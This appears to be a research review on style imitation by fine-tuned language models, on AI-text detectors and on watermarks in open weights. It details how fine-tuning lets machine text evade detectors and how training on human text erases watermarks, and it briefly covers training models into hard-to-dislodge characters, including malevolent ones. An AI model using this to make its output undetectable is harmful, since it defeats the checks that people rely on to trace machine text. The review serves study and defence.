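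The same 28 MFA writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online then compared pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written text or, with the author's original passage for comparison, the one closer to the author's style. The MFA writers never judged their own work. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

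The results come as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and anything higher favours the machine. These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers pick the machine text with probability p, the odds of picking it are p/(1 − p) and the odds of picking the human text are (1 − p)/p. Dividing one by the other gives

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to choosing the machine text 74% of the time. The table gives both ratios and percentages. The percentages after fine-tuning are the paper's own estimates, and those from before fine-tuning come from the formula.

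| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted | Machine text chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | Machine text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA readers, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

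When the model was only prompted, MFA readers clearly preferred the human imitations, while general readers had no clear preference on style and slightly preferred the quality of the model's writing. After the model was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its writing on both style and quality. But the general readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so their preference is an average of very mixed opinions.

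AI-text detectors showed an equally large change. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% and none. This fits the MFA readers' choices, since they were less likely to choose prompted texts with high detector scores. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect, but after fine-tuning that share was too small to distinguish from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes the default habits instead of just hiding them.

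The table isn't a pure before-and-after comparison, because the prompted results cover three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results cover one model and 30 authors. However, fine-tuning increased the machine's success on style for 29 of those 30 authors, with a median gain of 34 percentage points, and the difference in models and authors is unlikely to explain all of that gain. The researchers also regenerated the few fine-tuned texts that repeated an author's own words or left out required content, and used GPT-4o to correct errors in grammar and logic. The readers therefore judged output that had already been checked and corrected.

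A more important limit is that the fine-tuned texts were compared with other imitations, not with the author's own writing. Readers found them closer to Atwood, for example, than a talented graduate student's imitation. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that anyone would mistake them for Atwood's work.

The study also used a closed model throughout. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API and never held its weights, so OpenAI kept control of the resulting models. The researchers had tried the open-weight Llama 3.1 for the prompted part, but found that it followed long instructions poorly. Open models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o was released in 2024, so someone with a large open model could quite possibly get similar results today, though the study didn't test this.

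### Small open models

The evidence on open models comes from much smaller models and mostly relies on automatic scores. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) adapted two open models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to individual authors. The tasks were to write titles for the authors' research papers, write news headlines and paraphrase tweets. The main score, ROUGE-1, measures the overlap in single words between an output and what the author wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. On paper titles, Qwen scored 0.372 with five examples by the author in its prompt and 0.461 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also scored higher than prompting on average across the three tasks.

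Zhang and colleagues propose another way of getting most of this benefit, which leaves the weights alone. The program reads a sample of the author's writing and records at each position s how wrong the model's prediction was:

r_s = (1 for the token the author used, 0 for every other token) − (the model's probabilities)

If the model gave the author's actual word a probability of 0.2, that word's entry is 0.8, and every other word gets a negative entry. Fine-tuning uses the same errors to adjust the weights. The new method uses them to adjust the model's raw scores z while it is writing:

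z' = z + η Σ_s M_s r_s

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, and M_s estimates how far a correction at position s in the sample should carry over to the text being written. To estimate M_s, the program runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures which predictions rise and fall together. Anyone with the weights can do this at home, but a customer of a closed model normally lacks the access this requires. The method scored 0.440 on Qwen's paper titles and had the best average of the methods tested. In a comparison with limited computing budgets, it performed nearly as well as fine-tuning with less than 7% of the computation.

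These scores are weak evidence about style. A generated title can share words with the original because it describes the paper accurately, whether or not it sounds like the author. The scores do suggest that training a small model on an author's past writing works better than putting examples of that writing in a prompt.

In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) studied how large a model needs to be to imitate a person's style in longer prose. The system, InMyStyle, rewrites AI-edited paragraphs in the style of a particular user. Chakravorty trained it with LoRA on 414 paragraphs from one scientist's papers, paired with machine paraphrases, and tested it on 73 others. Four versions of the open model Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, had nearly the same overall scores, between 0.689 and 0.695 out of 1.

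It would be easy to conclude from this plateau that a tiny model can learn someone's style as well as a larger one. The components of the score suggest something else:

Q = 0.40A + 0.25C + 0.15T + 0.15R + 0.05S

A is the probability, according to a classifier, that the user wrote the text, C is how well the rewrite keeps the meaning, and T is its similarity to the user's original paragraph. R measures the removal of stock AI phrases, and S measures movement towards the user's habits, such as sentence length and punctuation. The authorship probability stayed between 0.51 and 0.53, close to even odds, and the movement towards the user's habits was near zero. High marks for preserving meaning and removing stock phrases offset these weak results. A program that returned every paragraph unchanged would score 0.35 before A and T were counted, because it would get full marks for C and half marks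 for R and S.

The authorship classifier is also limited because it was trained to separate the user's paragraphs from machine paraphrases of them, without any work by other scientists. Even a high value of A would therefore show only that a text resembled the user's writing more than a machine's.

So all four models learned to make text less machine-like, but none learned much of the individual style. Chakravorty also distinguishes "naturalization" from recovering a personal style, and finds better evidence for naturalization. Five AI judges scored how machine-written the text seemed, and their scores were on average 22% lower for the rewrites than for the paraphrases the system started from. The study covers one user, whose papers often had co-authors and belong to a genre that leaves little room for personality. A small model might have more to learn from a novelist's or blogger's writing.

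### From style to conduct

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves, and researchers studying this have used open-weight models from the start. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Sharan Maiya and colleagues trained three open-weight models to take on eleven characters, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. The models generated much of their own training material from a written description of each character. To check whether training had changed more than the tone, the researchers compared which traits the models tended to express before and after it.

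The trained characters were harder to dislodge with adversarial prompts than characters created by a system prompt or by steering the model's internal activity. Scores on common tests of ability hardly changed. Someone who holds the weights can therefore train a model to adopt a character, including an unpleasant one, that it is less likely to drop under pressure.

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, imitates human decisions. They built it by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. For people whose data was not used in training, Centaur predicted choices better than existing models from cognitive science did. It could also predict choices in experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure.

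Neither project copied a particular individual. The eleven characters are invented, and Centaur learned how people tend to choose in experiments from the choices of many participants. It can take account of a participant's earlier choices in the same session, but this falls far short of predicting how that person would act in ordinary life. Predicting a choice correctly also doesn't show that the model reached it the way a person would. The projects extend the work on style by showing that fine-tuning can give an open model lasting dispositions as well as a different voice.

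### Cost, data and remaining weaknesses

Imitating an author is fairly cheap. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's works and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but they would have delivered a finished draft, whereas the model's output would need a good deal of human steering and editing to become a book. InMyStyle needed only a single laptop graphics card.

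The amount of writing required is a bigger obstacle. Prompting needs very little, and the letter study used only one short text per person. Fine-tuning on books used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which describes the same experiment. Yet more books didn't produce better imitations. The researchers could use two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, but across all 30 authors, the size of the collection had almost no relation to readers' preferences.

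Two books is still more than most people ever write, at least in one genre, but a few hundred paragraphs of scientific prose gave InMyStyle almost nothing personal to learn. The amount an ordinary person would need to have written is somewhere in between, if there is a single answer. The two studies can't narrow the range because they differ in model size, kind of writing and measure of success. Someone with years of emails or blog posts may have written enough, but the studies of prompting suggest that such informal and varied writing is the hardest to imitate.

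Models also remain weak at writing long texts. Readers of the literary imitations saw at most 450 words at a time. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that models at the time could not sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without human help, though they expected this to change.

Almost all of these tests leave out people who know the writer well, who would be the hardest to fool. The online readers had one original passage to compare with, and an embedding is computed only from the words on the page. A spouse or an old colleague also knows which jokes the person makes and what they would never say in a condolence letter. Baumler and colleagues list among their open questions whether an audience familiar with the writers would notice the traces that the writers themselves had missed.

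## Can readers and detectors still recognise the text?

A moderator reading a post or a teacher marking an essay can rarely consult the author's spouse or an old colleague, so they have to judge from the text, perhaps with the help of a detector. Current detectors catch nearly everything that a chatbot writes from a plain request. They miss about one text in eight when the chatbot has samples of an author's writing to imitate, and some do no better than chance on text from models fine-tuned to write like people.

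### What detectors measure

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is by running it through a language model and recording the probability p that the model gives each token. They often summarise these probabilities as perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log(p). If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Machine text usually has a lower perplexity than human text, because the program that wrote it mostly picked tokens to which its model gave a high probability, and other models tend to make similar predictions.

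According to Epoch AI, GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies over the text. DetectGPT checks whether small rewordings make a text less probable, as they usually do when a machine wrote it, and Fast-DetectGPT is a faster version. Binoculars compares the predictions of two open models, so it doesn't need the model that wrote the text. Post-training probably accounts for part of what these programs detect, since it concentrates probability on fewer ways of writing. Other detectors flagged post-trained text far more often than base text, but Fast-DetectGPT did not, so post-training can't account for everything they detect.

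Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, neural networks trained on many labelled texts to separate human writing from machine writing. Such a network can use any difference between the two sets, and if most of the machine texts come from chatbots answering ordinary requests, the most obvious difference is the chatbots' default style. A classifier can also fail on an unfamiliar kind of writing. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took classifiers trained on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on text from five other models. One classifier kept an AUROC (a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of at least 0.976 on familiar material, but another fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on a different collection of questions and answers, whichever model had written the answers.

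Style embeddings can also be used to detect machine text. Texts by many people are spread widely in the embedding, while a model's texts tend to lie close together, so a program can flag any text that falls near a known cluster of machine text. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* found that most models' imitations of Amazon reviewers still formed such clusters. A successful imitation therefore has to lose the model's own style as well as acquire the person's.

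None of these methods needs the developer's cooperation, unlike a watermark, which the developer adds to the text. But all of them depend on machine text differing from human text, and customisation can reduce that difference.

### A limit on every detector

A detector's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts it flags. Lowering the cut-off score for flagging a text raises both rates. AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR, summarises performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text.

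Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, showed that the difference between human and machine writing sets a ceiling on AUROC. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, defines as

TV = max over E of |P_human(E) − P_machine(E)|

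Here E is any set of texts, such as all texts containing the word "tapestry", and P(E) is the chance that a text from a given source belongs to that set. TV is 0 if the machine writes each text as often as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so its TPR can exceed its FPR by at most TV. Since TPR can't exceed 1 either,

TPR ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1)

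Averaging this limit over all values of FPR from 0 to 1 gives the area under the highest possible curve:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could then catch at most 21% of machine texts.

The ceiling of 0.68 applies to any detector, even one with complete knowledge of both sources. A detector could reach it only if a fifth of machine texts were ones no person would write, a fifth of human texts were ones the machine would never write, and the rest were indistinguishable. If the differences are less clear-cut, even the best detector scores below 0.68.

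The theorem doesn't give a value of TV for any real model, and nobody can compute TV over all possible texts, but a detector's results can set a lower bound. If a detector catches 75% of one kind of machine text and never flags human text, TV for that kind of text must be at least 0.75. The theorem is therefore most useful for describing the effect of imitation. Training a model to write like people aims to reduce TV, and each reduction lowers the limit on how well any detector can perform.

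Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but think the pessimism goes too far, because someone checking a social media account can collect many posts. Suppose a test flags 60% of a machine's posts and 40% of a person's. The test is nearly useless on one post, but over 100 posts it would flag about 60 of the machine's and 40 of the person's, and a cut-off at 50 would misjudge only about 2% of accounts. Enough texts will separate any two sources that differ at all, and longer texts help for the same reason. The number of texts required grows roughly in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples it.

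This works well for a bot that posts every hour, but it is much less useful to a teacher with one essay, or to anyone checking an account whose owner writes some posts and generates others. The simplest version of the calculation also assumes that the posts are independent samples, but a hundred near-copies of one message would provide far less evidence than a hundred separate messages.

### Three commercial detectors

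Epoch tested how much of the difference remains when a model works only from a prompt. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. All the passages predate ChatGPT. For each writer, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages and wrote a new one in the same style. Each model also wrote a passage on the same topic from a basic prompt with no samples, which gave 297 passages of each kind.

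On the plainly prompted passages, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. The imitations were harder:

| Detector | Missed, blogs | Missed, fiction | Missed, scientific | Missed, all imitations | Human passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 4% | 1% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 6% | 2% | 24% | 11% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 19% | 5% | 29% | 18% | 4% |

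The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports an average miss rate of 13%. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed", which Epoch counted as a miss because no passage had two authors. Counting these labels as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

Imitation worked best in scientific prose, perhaps because the models' default style is faint there. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the style was detectable until the models had samples to follow. Each detector identified at least 98 of the 99 scientific passages written from basic prompts.

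Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific imitations, missing 16 of 33 (48%). Gemini may have copied from its samples, as it did with the Amazon reviews, and Epoch reports no check for that. With only 33 passages for each combination of model and genre, the exact percentages are uncertain.

The results suggest that prompting leaves a large difference between human and machine text. Pangram caught 75% of the scientific imitations without flagging any human passage, so the total variation distance (TV) was probably around 0.75 or more even in the hardest genre. Epoch tested only prompting, not fine-tuning, paraphrasing tools or manual editing. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on authors' books, the share of literary imitations that Pangram flagged fell from 97% to 3%.

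### Fine-tuned models on social media

Fine-tuning also makes detectors harder to build, because developers may have no text from the altered model to train them on. To measure how much this matters, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 posts about 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and climate change. They used two open models from Meta and two closed ones from OpenAI, both as released and after fine-tuning on unrelated tweets. They compared these posts with 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022.

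The table gives the share of posts that detectors classified correctly. Humans wrote half of the test posts, so guessing would score 50%. The results for fine-tuned models come from the versions trained on more data.

| Model | As released, classifier trained on its posts | Fine-tuned, classifier trained on its posts | Fine-tuned, classifier trained on the released version's posts | GPTZero, as released | GPTZero, fine-tuned |
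|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 55.9% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 50.6% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 50.5% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

When trained on posts by the same fine-tuned model, the classifier still did clearly better than guessing, with 71.6% accuracy for GPT-4o. On a test set that is half human, the highest possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and model posts. TV is therefore at least 0.43 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and almost 1 for the released version. Fine-tuning removed much of what this classifier had been using, though a better classifier might find differences it missed.

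Without training on posts from the fine-tuned model, detectors' accuracy falls close to chance. The classifier trained on the released version's posts was almost useless, which fits the idea that it had mainly learned the default style. GPTZero did no better, and no ready-made detector scored above 61% on a fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning almost eliminated some easily recognised differences between GPT-4o's writing and human writing. Dawkins and colleagues compared GPT-4o's posts with human ones using an effect size from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent difference. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o used far more emojis (0.92) and wrote longer posts (0.60). Afterwards, the effect was 0.05 for emojis and 0.08 for length.

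People did worse than the classifiers. In an online study with 250 participants, readers correctly identified the source of 61.2% of posts when the machine posts came from the released GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version. Even the released model's emoji-heavy default style gave most readers little help in judging a single tweet.

A defender who doesn't have the private model could fine-tune a similar one and learn from its output. Dawkins and colleagues tried this with models that differed only in how much of the same training data they had used, and concluded that close relatives are not a workable substitute. Their classifier results are a little more encouraging, because training on a relative's posts preserved most of the accuracy in two cases. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2% for one Llama model and from 71.9% to 69.4% for the GPT-4o model in the table (the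 71.9% comes from a separate run). But a classifier that is wrong about 30% of the time is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone, and a real defender would also have to guess what data the other side had used.

Tweets are a severe test for detectors because such short texts give them little to analyse. Longer texts can still evade detection, as the fine-tuned literary imitations show. GPTZero and its competitors have changed since 2025, so the table is better evidence of the effect of fine-tuning than of the accuracy of any current product.

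Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. Dawkins and colleagues trained the models only to sound like people on social media, without trying to defeat a particular detector. Many legitimate users also want models that sound like this.

### When the evidence points the wrong way

A detector that scores below chance is more dangerous than one that guesses at random, because it tends to rank human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) found several cases of this using StyloBench, a collection of human texts and machine imitations of their authors.

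The literary part of StyloBench covers seven authors, from Plato to Jane Austen. Gao and colleagues trained three open models on each author's work and had them continue passages from their opening words. For the part based on blogs, they gave four larger models a prompt containing one to three posts by the same blogger. They then ran seven detectors that score text using word probabilities and need no training. The table compares the detectors' AUROC on some of these imitations and on ordinary ChatGPT text. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about each next word.

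| Machine text | Average of seven detectors | Fast-DetectGPT | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, ChatGPT | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Blog imitations, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Blog imitations, GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Literary imitations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Literary imitations, Phi-4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Literary imitations, Qwen3 4B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

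Fast-DetectGPT's score of 0.09 means it ranked the human passage as more machine-like than the imitation about 91% of the time. Reversing its verdicts would have made it an excellent detector. But someone with an unlabelled text doesn't know whether it is an imitation, so they can't tell whether to reverse the verdict.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to a "feature-inversion trap", in which some property of the text distinguishes machine from human writing in general but has the opposite relationship in imitations. To look for such a property, they represented each text by the internal activity of GPT-2, an early open model, as a list of numbers. Let v_G be the difference between the lists for a machine text and a human text in general writing, and v_S the same difference among the imitations. For a direction w, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in the list, they calculated

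q(w) = (w · v_G)(w · v_S)

The product q(w) is negative when the difference between machine and human texts in direction w has opposite signs in the two settings. The chosen direction is the one with the most negative total when q(w) is added up over many groups of texts. How much machine and human texts differed in this direction closely tracked the detectors' success, with rank correlations of about 0.77 to 0.87 in absolute value for six of the seven detectors.

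Differences in variety may explain why some detectors mistake a model's imitation for human writing and the author's own prose for machine output. Many of these detectors assume that people write more varied text than machines do. A model imitating an author may produce text that is more varied and less coherent than the author's controlled prose, so it fits their criterion for human writing better.

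Personalisation may not be the only cause of the reversal. For the literary part, Gao and colleagues say they trained base models, which would never have acquired an assistant's style, and their main results don't include the same models without the author training. Some of the reversal could therefore come from using base models. That can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o had been through post-training and its blog imitations also brought the average below 0.5. Imitation doesn't always cause a reversal, since Qwen2.5 72B produced almost no change in the same test.

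The main test left out trained classifiers such as Pangram. According to Gao and colleagues, classifiers trained on personalised text can do well on text of the same kind but transfer poorly to other kinds. The reversal is mainly a reason for caution about free, ready-made scores, and about relying on a single score without knowing how the text was produced.

### Looking for the original model

Fine-tuning changes a model's style, but most of its weights stay close to their released values, so defenders can look for traces of the original model. In *PhantomHunter*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran texts by fine-tuned models through several released models and recorded the probability of each token. Texts from models that shared a base model usually had the most similar probability patterns, which they call a family trait.

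PhantomHunter, their detector, uses this as follows. It runs a text through one released model from each of three families (Llama, Gemma and Mistral) and summarises the three lists of probabilities. One part of the program estimates which family the text would belong to if a machine wrote it. Three specialised classifiers, one per family, then judge whether a machine did write it, and the program weights their verdicts by the family estimate:

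machine score = Σ_i (probability of family i) × (verdict of classifier i)

PhantomHunter is trained on texts from the released models and from some of their fine-tuned versions. It is then tested on texts from fine-tuned versions left out of its training, which were themselves tuned on data from a different subject. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PhantomHunter caught 99.45% of the machine-generated texts. The best of four commercial detectors caught 69.9% and the worst 32.8%.

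This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that relatives of a private model are a poor substitute for the model itself, because the tasks were quite different. Shi and colleagues used scientific abstracts and answers to questions, which are usually longer than tweets, and fine-tuned their models on academic subjects or on topics such as finance and medicine. This taught the models what to write about, and perhaps the conventions of a field, but didn't push them to sound like a particular person or to drop the manner of an assistant. PhantomHunter shows that traces of the original model can survive private fine-tuning, but these tests don't address whether the traces survive training on an individual's emails or novels.

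The test set was also narrow. It contained 820 human texts, so a false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to about eight of them, and the three model families were old even in 2025. A detector built this way needs a copy of each ancestor, which takes a lot of memory and isn't possible for closed models. It often misidentified the family a text came from. Shi and colleagues advise against using the result as the sole basis for disciplining a student.

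A more direct approach is to collect text from every model that people are likely to use. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) trains separate detectors for individual models or families and reports up to 99.6% accuracy per token on text from 21 models. This could work well for popular releases, but it can't cover a version that exists only on one person's computer.

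Newer style encoders are designed to need very few examples. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, define style as whatever changes when someone paraphrases a text. They have a model paraphrase a human post, then train a network to reconstruct the original from the paraphrase and two lists of numbers, one for the original's meaning and one for its style. An existing program supplies the meaning list and stays fixed during training, so the style list has to capture what remains, such as punctuation, word choice and sentence structure.

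Given five texts from a suspect model, the encoder can flag other texts whose style embeddings are close to theirs. Rivera Soto and colleagues evaluated it using a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates of up to 1%, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The encoder scored 96 with five examples and 69 with one. The best earlier style embedding, from the LUAR family that researchers also use to measure impersonation, scored 89 with five. A version of the encoder that needs no examples from the suspect model had a higher full AUROC than a conventional classifier on unfamiliar models (0.97 against 0.93), but a lower one on unfamiliar subjects (0.91 against 0.95).

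Five examples are few enough that a moderator who has already identified some posts from an influence campaign could supply them, but a teacher usually couldn't. The version without examples depends on machine text forming a compact cluster while human writing is spread out, and fine-tuning on a person's writing tends to break up that pattern. Its benchmarks use text from released models such as GPT-4 and Llama, so the high scores don't yet show how well it detects text from models fine-tuned on one author.

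### What a flag is worth

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 500. Its detector wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human essays, or 95. If it also catches 87% of the machine essays, the average rate for Epoch's imitations, it flags another 435, so a machine wrote 82% of the 530 flagged essays. If the machine essays were all as hard to detect as the text from the fine-tuned literary models, of which Pangram caught 3%, the detector would catch only 15, and a machine would have written 14% of the 110 flagged essays.

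The general formula, with s for the share of machine texts, is

chance that a flag is right = s × TPR / (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR)

The detector flags 95 innocent students in both cases. Customisation reduces the number of correct flags without adding false ones, so most of the remaining flags are mistakes.

The 14% figure applies if everyone who submits machine text has fine-tuned a model. If only a tenth of them had, and the detector caught all the rest, it would flag about 90% of the machine essays, and about 83% of the essays it flagged would be machine-written. The detector would look reliable to the university even though it missed nearly everyone who had fine-tuned a model to avoid it.

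A lower false-positive rate makes a flag much more reliable. At 0.1% instead of 1%, a flag would be right about 61% of the time, even with a 3% detection rate. Pangram and GPTZero may be that good, since neither flagged any of Epoch's 495 human passages, but the sample is too small to establish it. Even if the passages were fully independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The rate also depends on the kind of writing. Originality.ai flagged 16 of 165 human fiction passages and caught 95% of fiction imitations. At those rates, if 5% of short stories were machine-written, a flag on one would be right only about a third of the time.

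The absence of a flag can be equally uninformative. If a detector catches 87% of machine-written essays, fewer than 1% of the essays it doesn't flag are machine-written, so the lack of a flag is good evidence that a person wrote the essay. That share rises to 4.9% if the detector catches only 3%, which is almost the same as the share among all the essays.

An accused student may also find it hard to contest the verdict. According to The Decoder, Pangram's founder has called the company's detector a black box because nobody can trace how it reached a decision. Dawkins and colleagues say detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often than others, such as groups that differ in language skill. They treat a detector's output as one piece of evidence among several. For social media, they recommend also looking at how often an account posts, what its profile contains and whether it acts together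 with other accounts, none of which changes when someone fine-tunes the model.

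## Can a watermark in the weights survive customisation?

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer puts into generated text so that a test can find it later. Unlike the differences that detectors rely on, this pattern has nothing to do with tone or vocabulary, and readers don't notice it. It works well while the developer controls how the text is generated. Once other people hold the weights, the watermark has to be in the weights themselves, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to gradually remove it.

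### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed what is still the most prominent design. To write each token, the generating program takes five steps:

1. It runs the model on the text so far and gets a raw score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It turns the previous token into a number using a hash, a function whose results look random but are always the same for the same input.
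3. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
4. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
5. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

The effect of δ depends on how much choice the model has. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, δ = 2 raises the green one's chance from 50% to 88%. But if a red token has a 99% chance and all the alternatives are green, their combined chance only rises from 1% to about 7%, so the model can still follow "Barack" with "Obama". As a result, very predictable text, such as a line of standard code or a memorised quotation, hardly carries the watermark.

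Anyone who knows the hash and the random number generator can run the test without the model. The test rebuilds the green list at every position, counts the green tokens g among the T tokens of the text, and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is its standard deviation. For a text of 200 tokens at γ = 0.5, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. If the text has 130 green tokens, z is 30/7.07, or 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. If the text has 108 green tokens, z is 1.1, and roughly one unmarked text in seven would score at least that high. A count of 108 therefore can't show whether the text is watermarked, since a weak watermark could also produce it.

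In their test with 200-token texts and δ = 2, marked texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold. Detecting a weaker mark takes more text. A model that picked green tokens 54% of the time, as in the example with 108 green tokens, would need about 2,500 tokens to reach z = 4.

### Moving the mark into the weights

All five steps happen in the program that runs the model and leave the weights unchanged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the scheme for proprietary models, whose providers control that program. Someone who downloads the weights chooses which program to run. If it lacks the green-list step, the text has no watermark, whether or not the user wanted to avoid one.

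In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore tried to train the model itself to produce the watermark. In one method, they trained a copy of a model, without the green-list step, to match the probabilities the original produced with it. In another, they fine-tuned a model on 640,000 watermarked samples. Both methods worked for strong watermarks, but subtler ones were harder to learn. They also found that further fine-tuning on normal text could remove the learned watermark.

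The student may not learn the whole rule in the first place. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a detection AUROC of 0.99 for a watermarked teacher and 0.84 for its student. When the green list depended on the previous two tokens instead of one, the AUROC for a student was 0.54, barely above guessing.

Xue and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain why fine-tuning damages the watermark so badly. The mark collapsed when they fine-tuned a watermarked model on raw text, but survived when they used watermarked text. People write without knowing the green list, so at γ = 0.5 about half of their tokens are red. Suppose two tokens are equally common in human text, and the watermarked model gives the green one 88% and the red one 12%. Its average loss, measured as −log(p), is about 1.1, compared with about 0.7 for a model that gives each 50%. Training on human text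 therefore reduces the bias even if nobody intends it to, and a model that reproduced a person's writing perfectly would have no watermark.

### The provable scheme and its assumptions

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, which needs no training. It adds a fixed random number to the raw score of each token in the vocabulary and stores these numbers with the weights. The detector adds up the numbers for the tokens in a text. In unmarked text, the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel out, but text from the marked model contains too many tokens with positive numbers.

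According to Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, the word "provably" rests on the assumption that attackers change the model at random, which they regard as unrealistic. Random changes don't tend to cancel the hidden numbers, so a mark could plausibly withstand many of them. Fine-tuning on human text isn't random in this sense, because it pulls the probabilities back towards their unmarked values.

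The scheme also depends on the holder leaving the added numbers in place. Xue and colleagues point out that the standard versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral have no such component, so a developer has to add one, which makes it easy to find and remove. A proof about damage to the weights does not protect against someone who recognises the added component and removes it.

### What fine-tuning did to the marks

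Gloaguen and colleagues introduced the term durability for how well a watermark remains detectable after someone changes the weights. They put several marks into Llama 2 7B, altered the model in ways common among ordinary users, and had it write 200-token continuations of news articles. The table gives the share of continuations in which the test detected the mark, for three of the schemes. GaussMark, like the scheme of Christ and colleagues, adds random noise directly, but to weights the model already has. The test wrongly flags 5% of unmarked text, so a detection rate of 5% would be no better than chance.

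| Change to the model | Trained-in green list | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| LoRA on maths problems | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths problems | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 23% | 29% |

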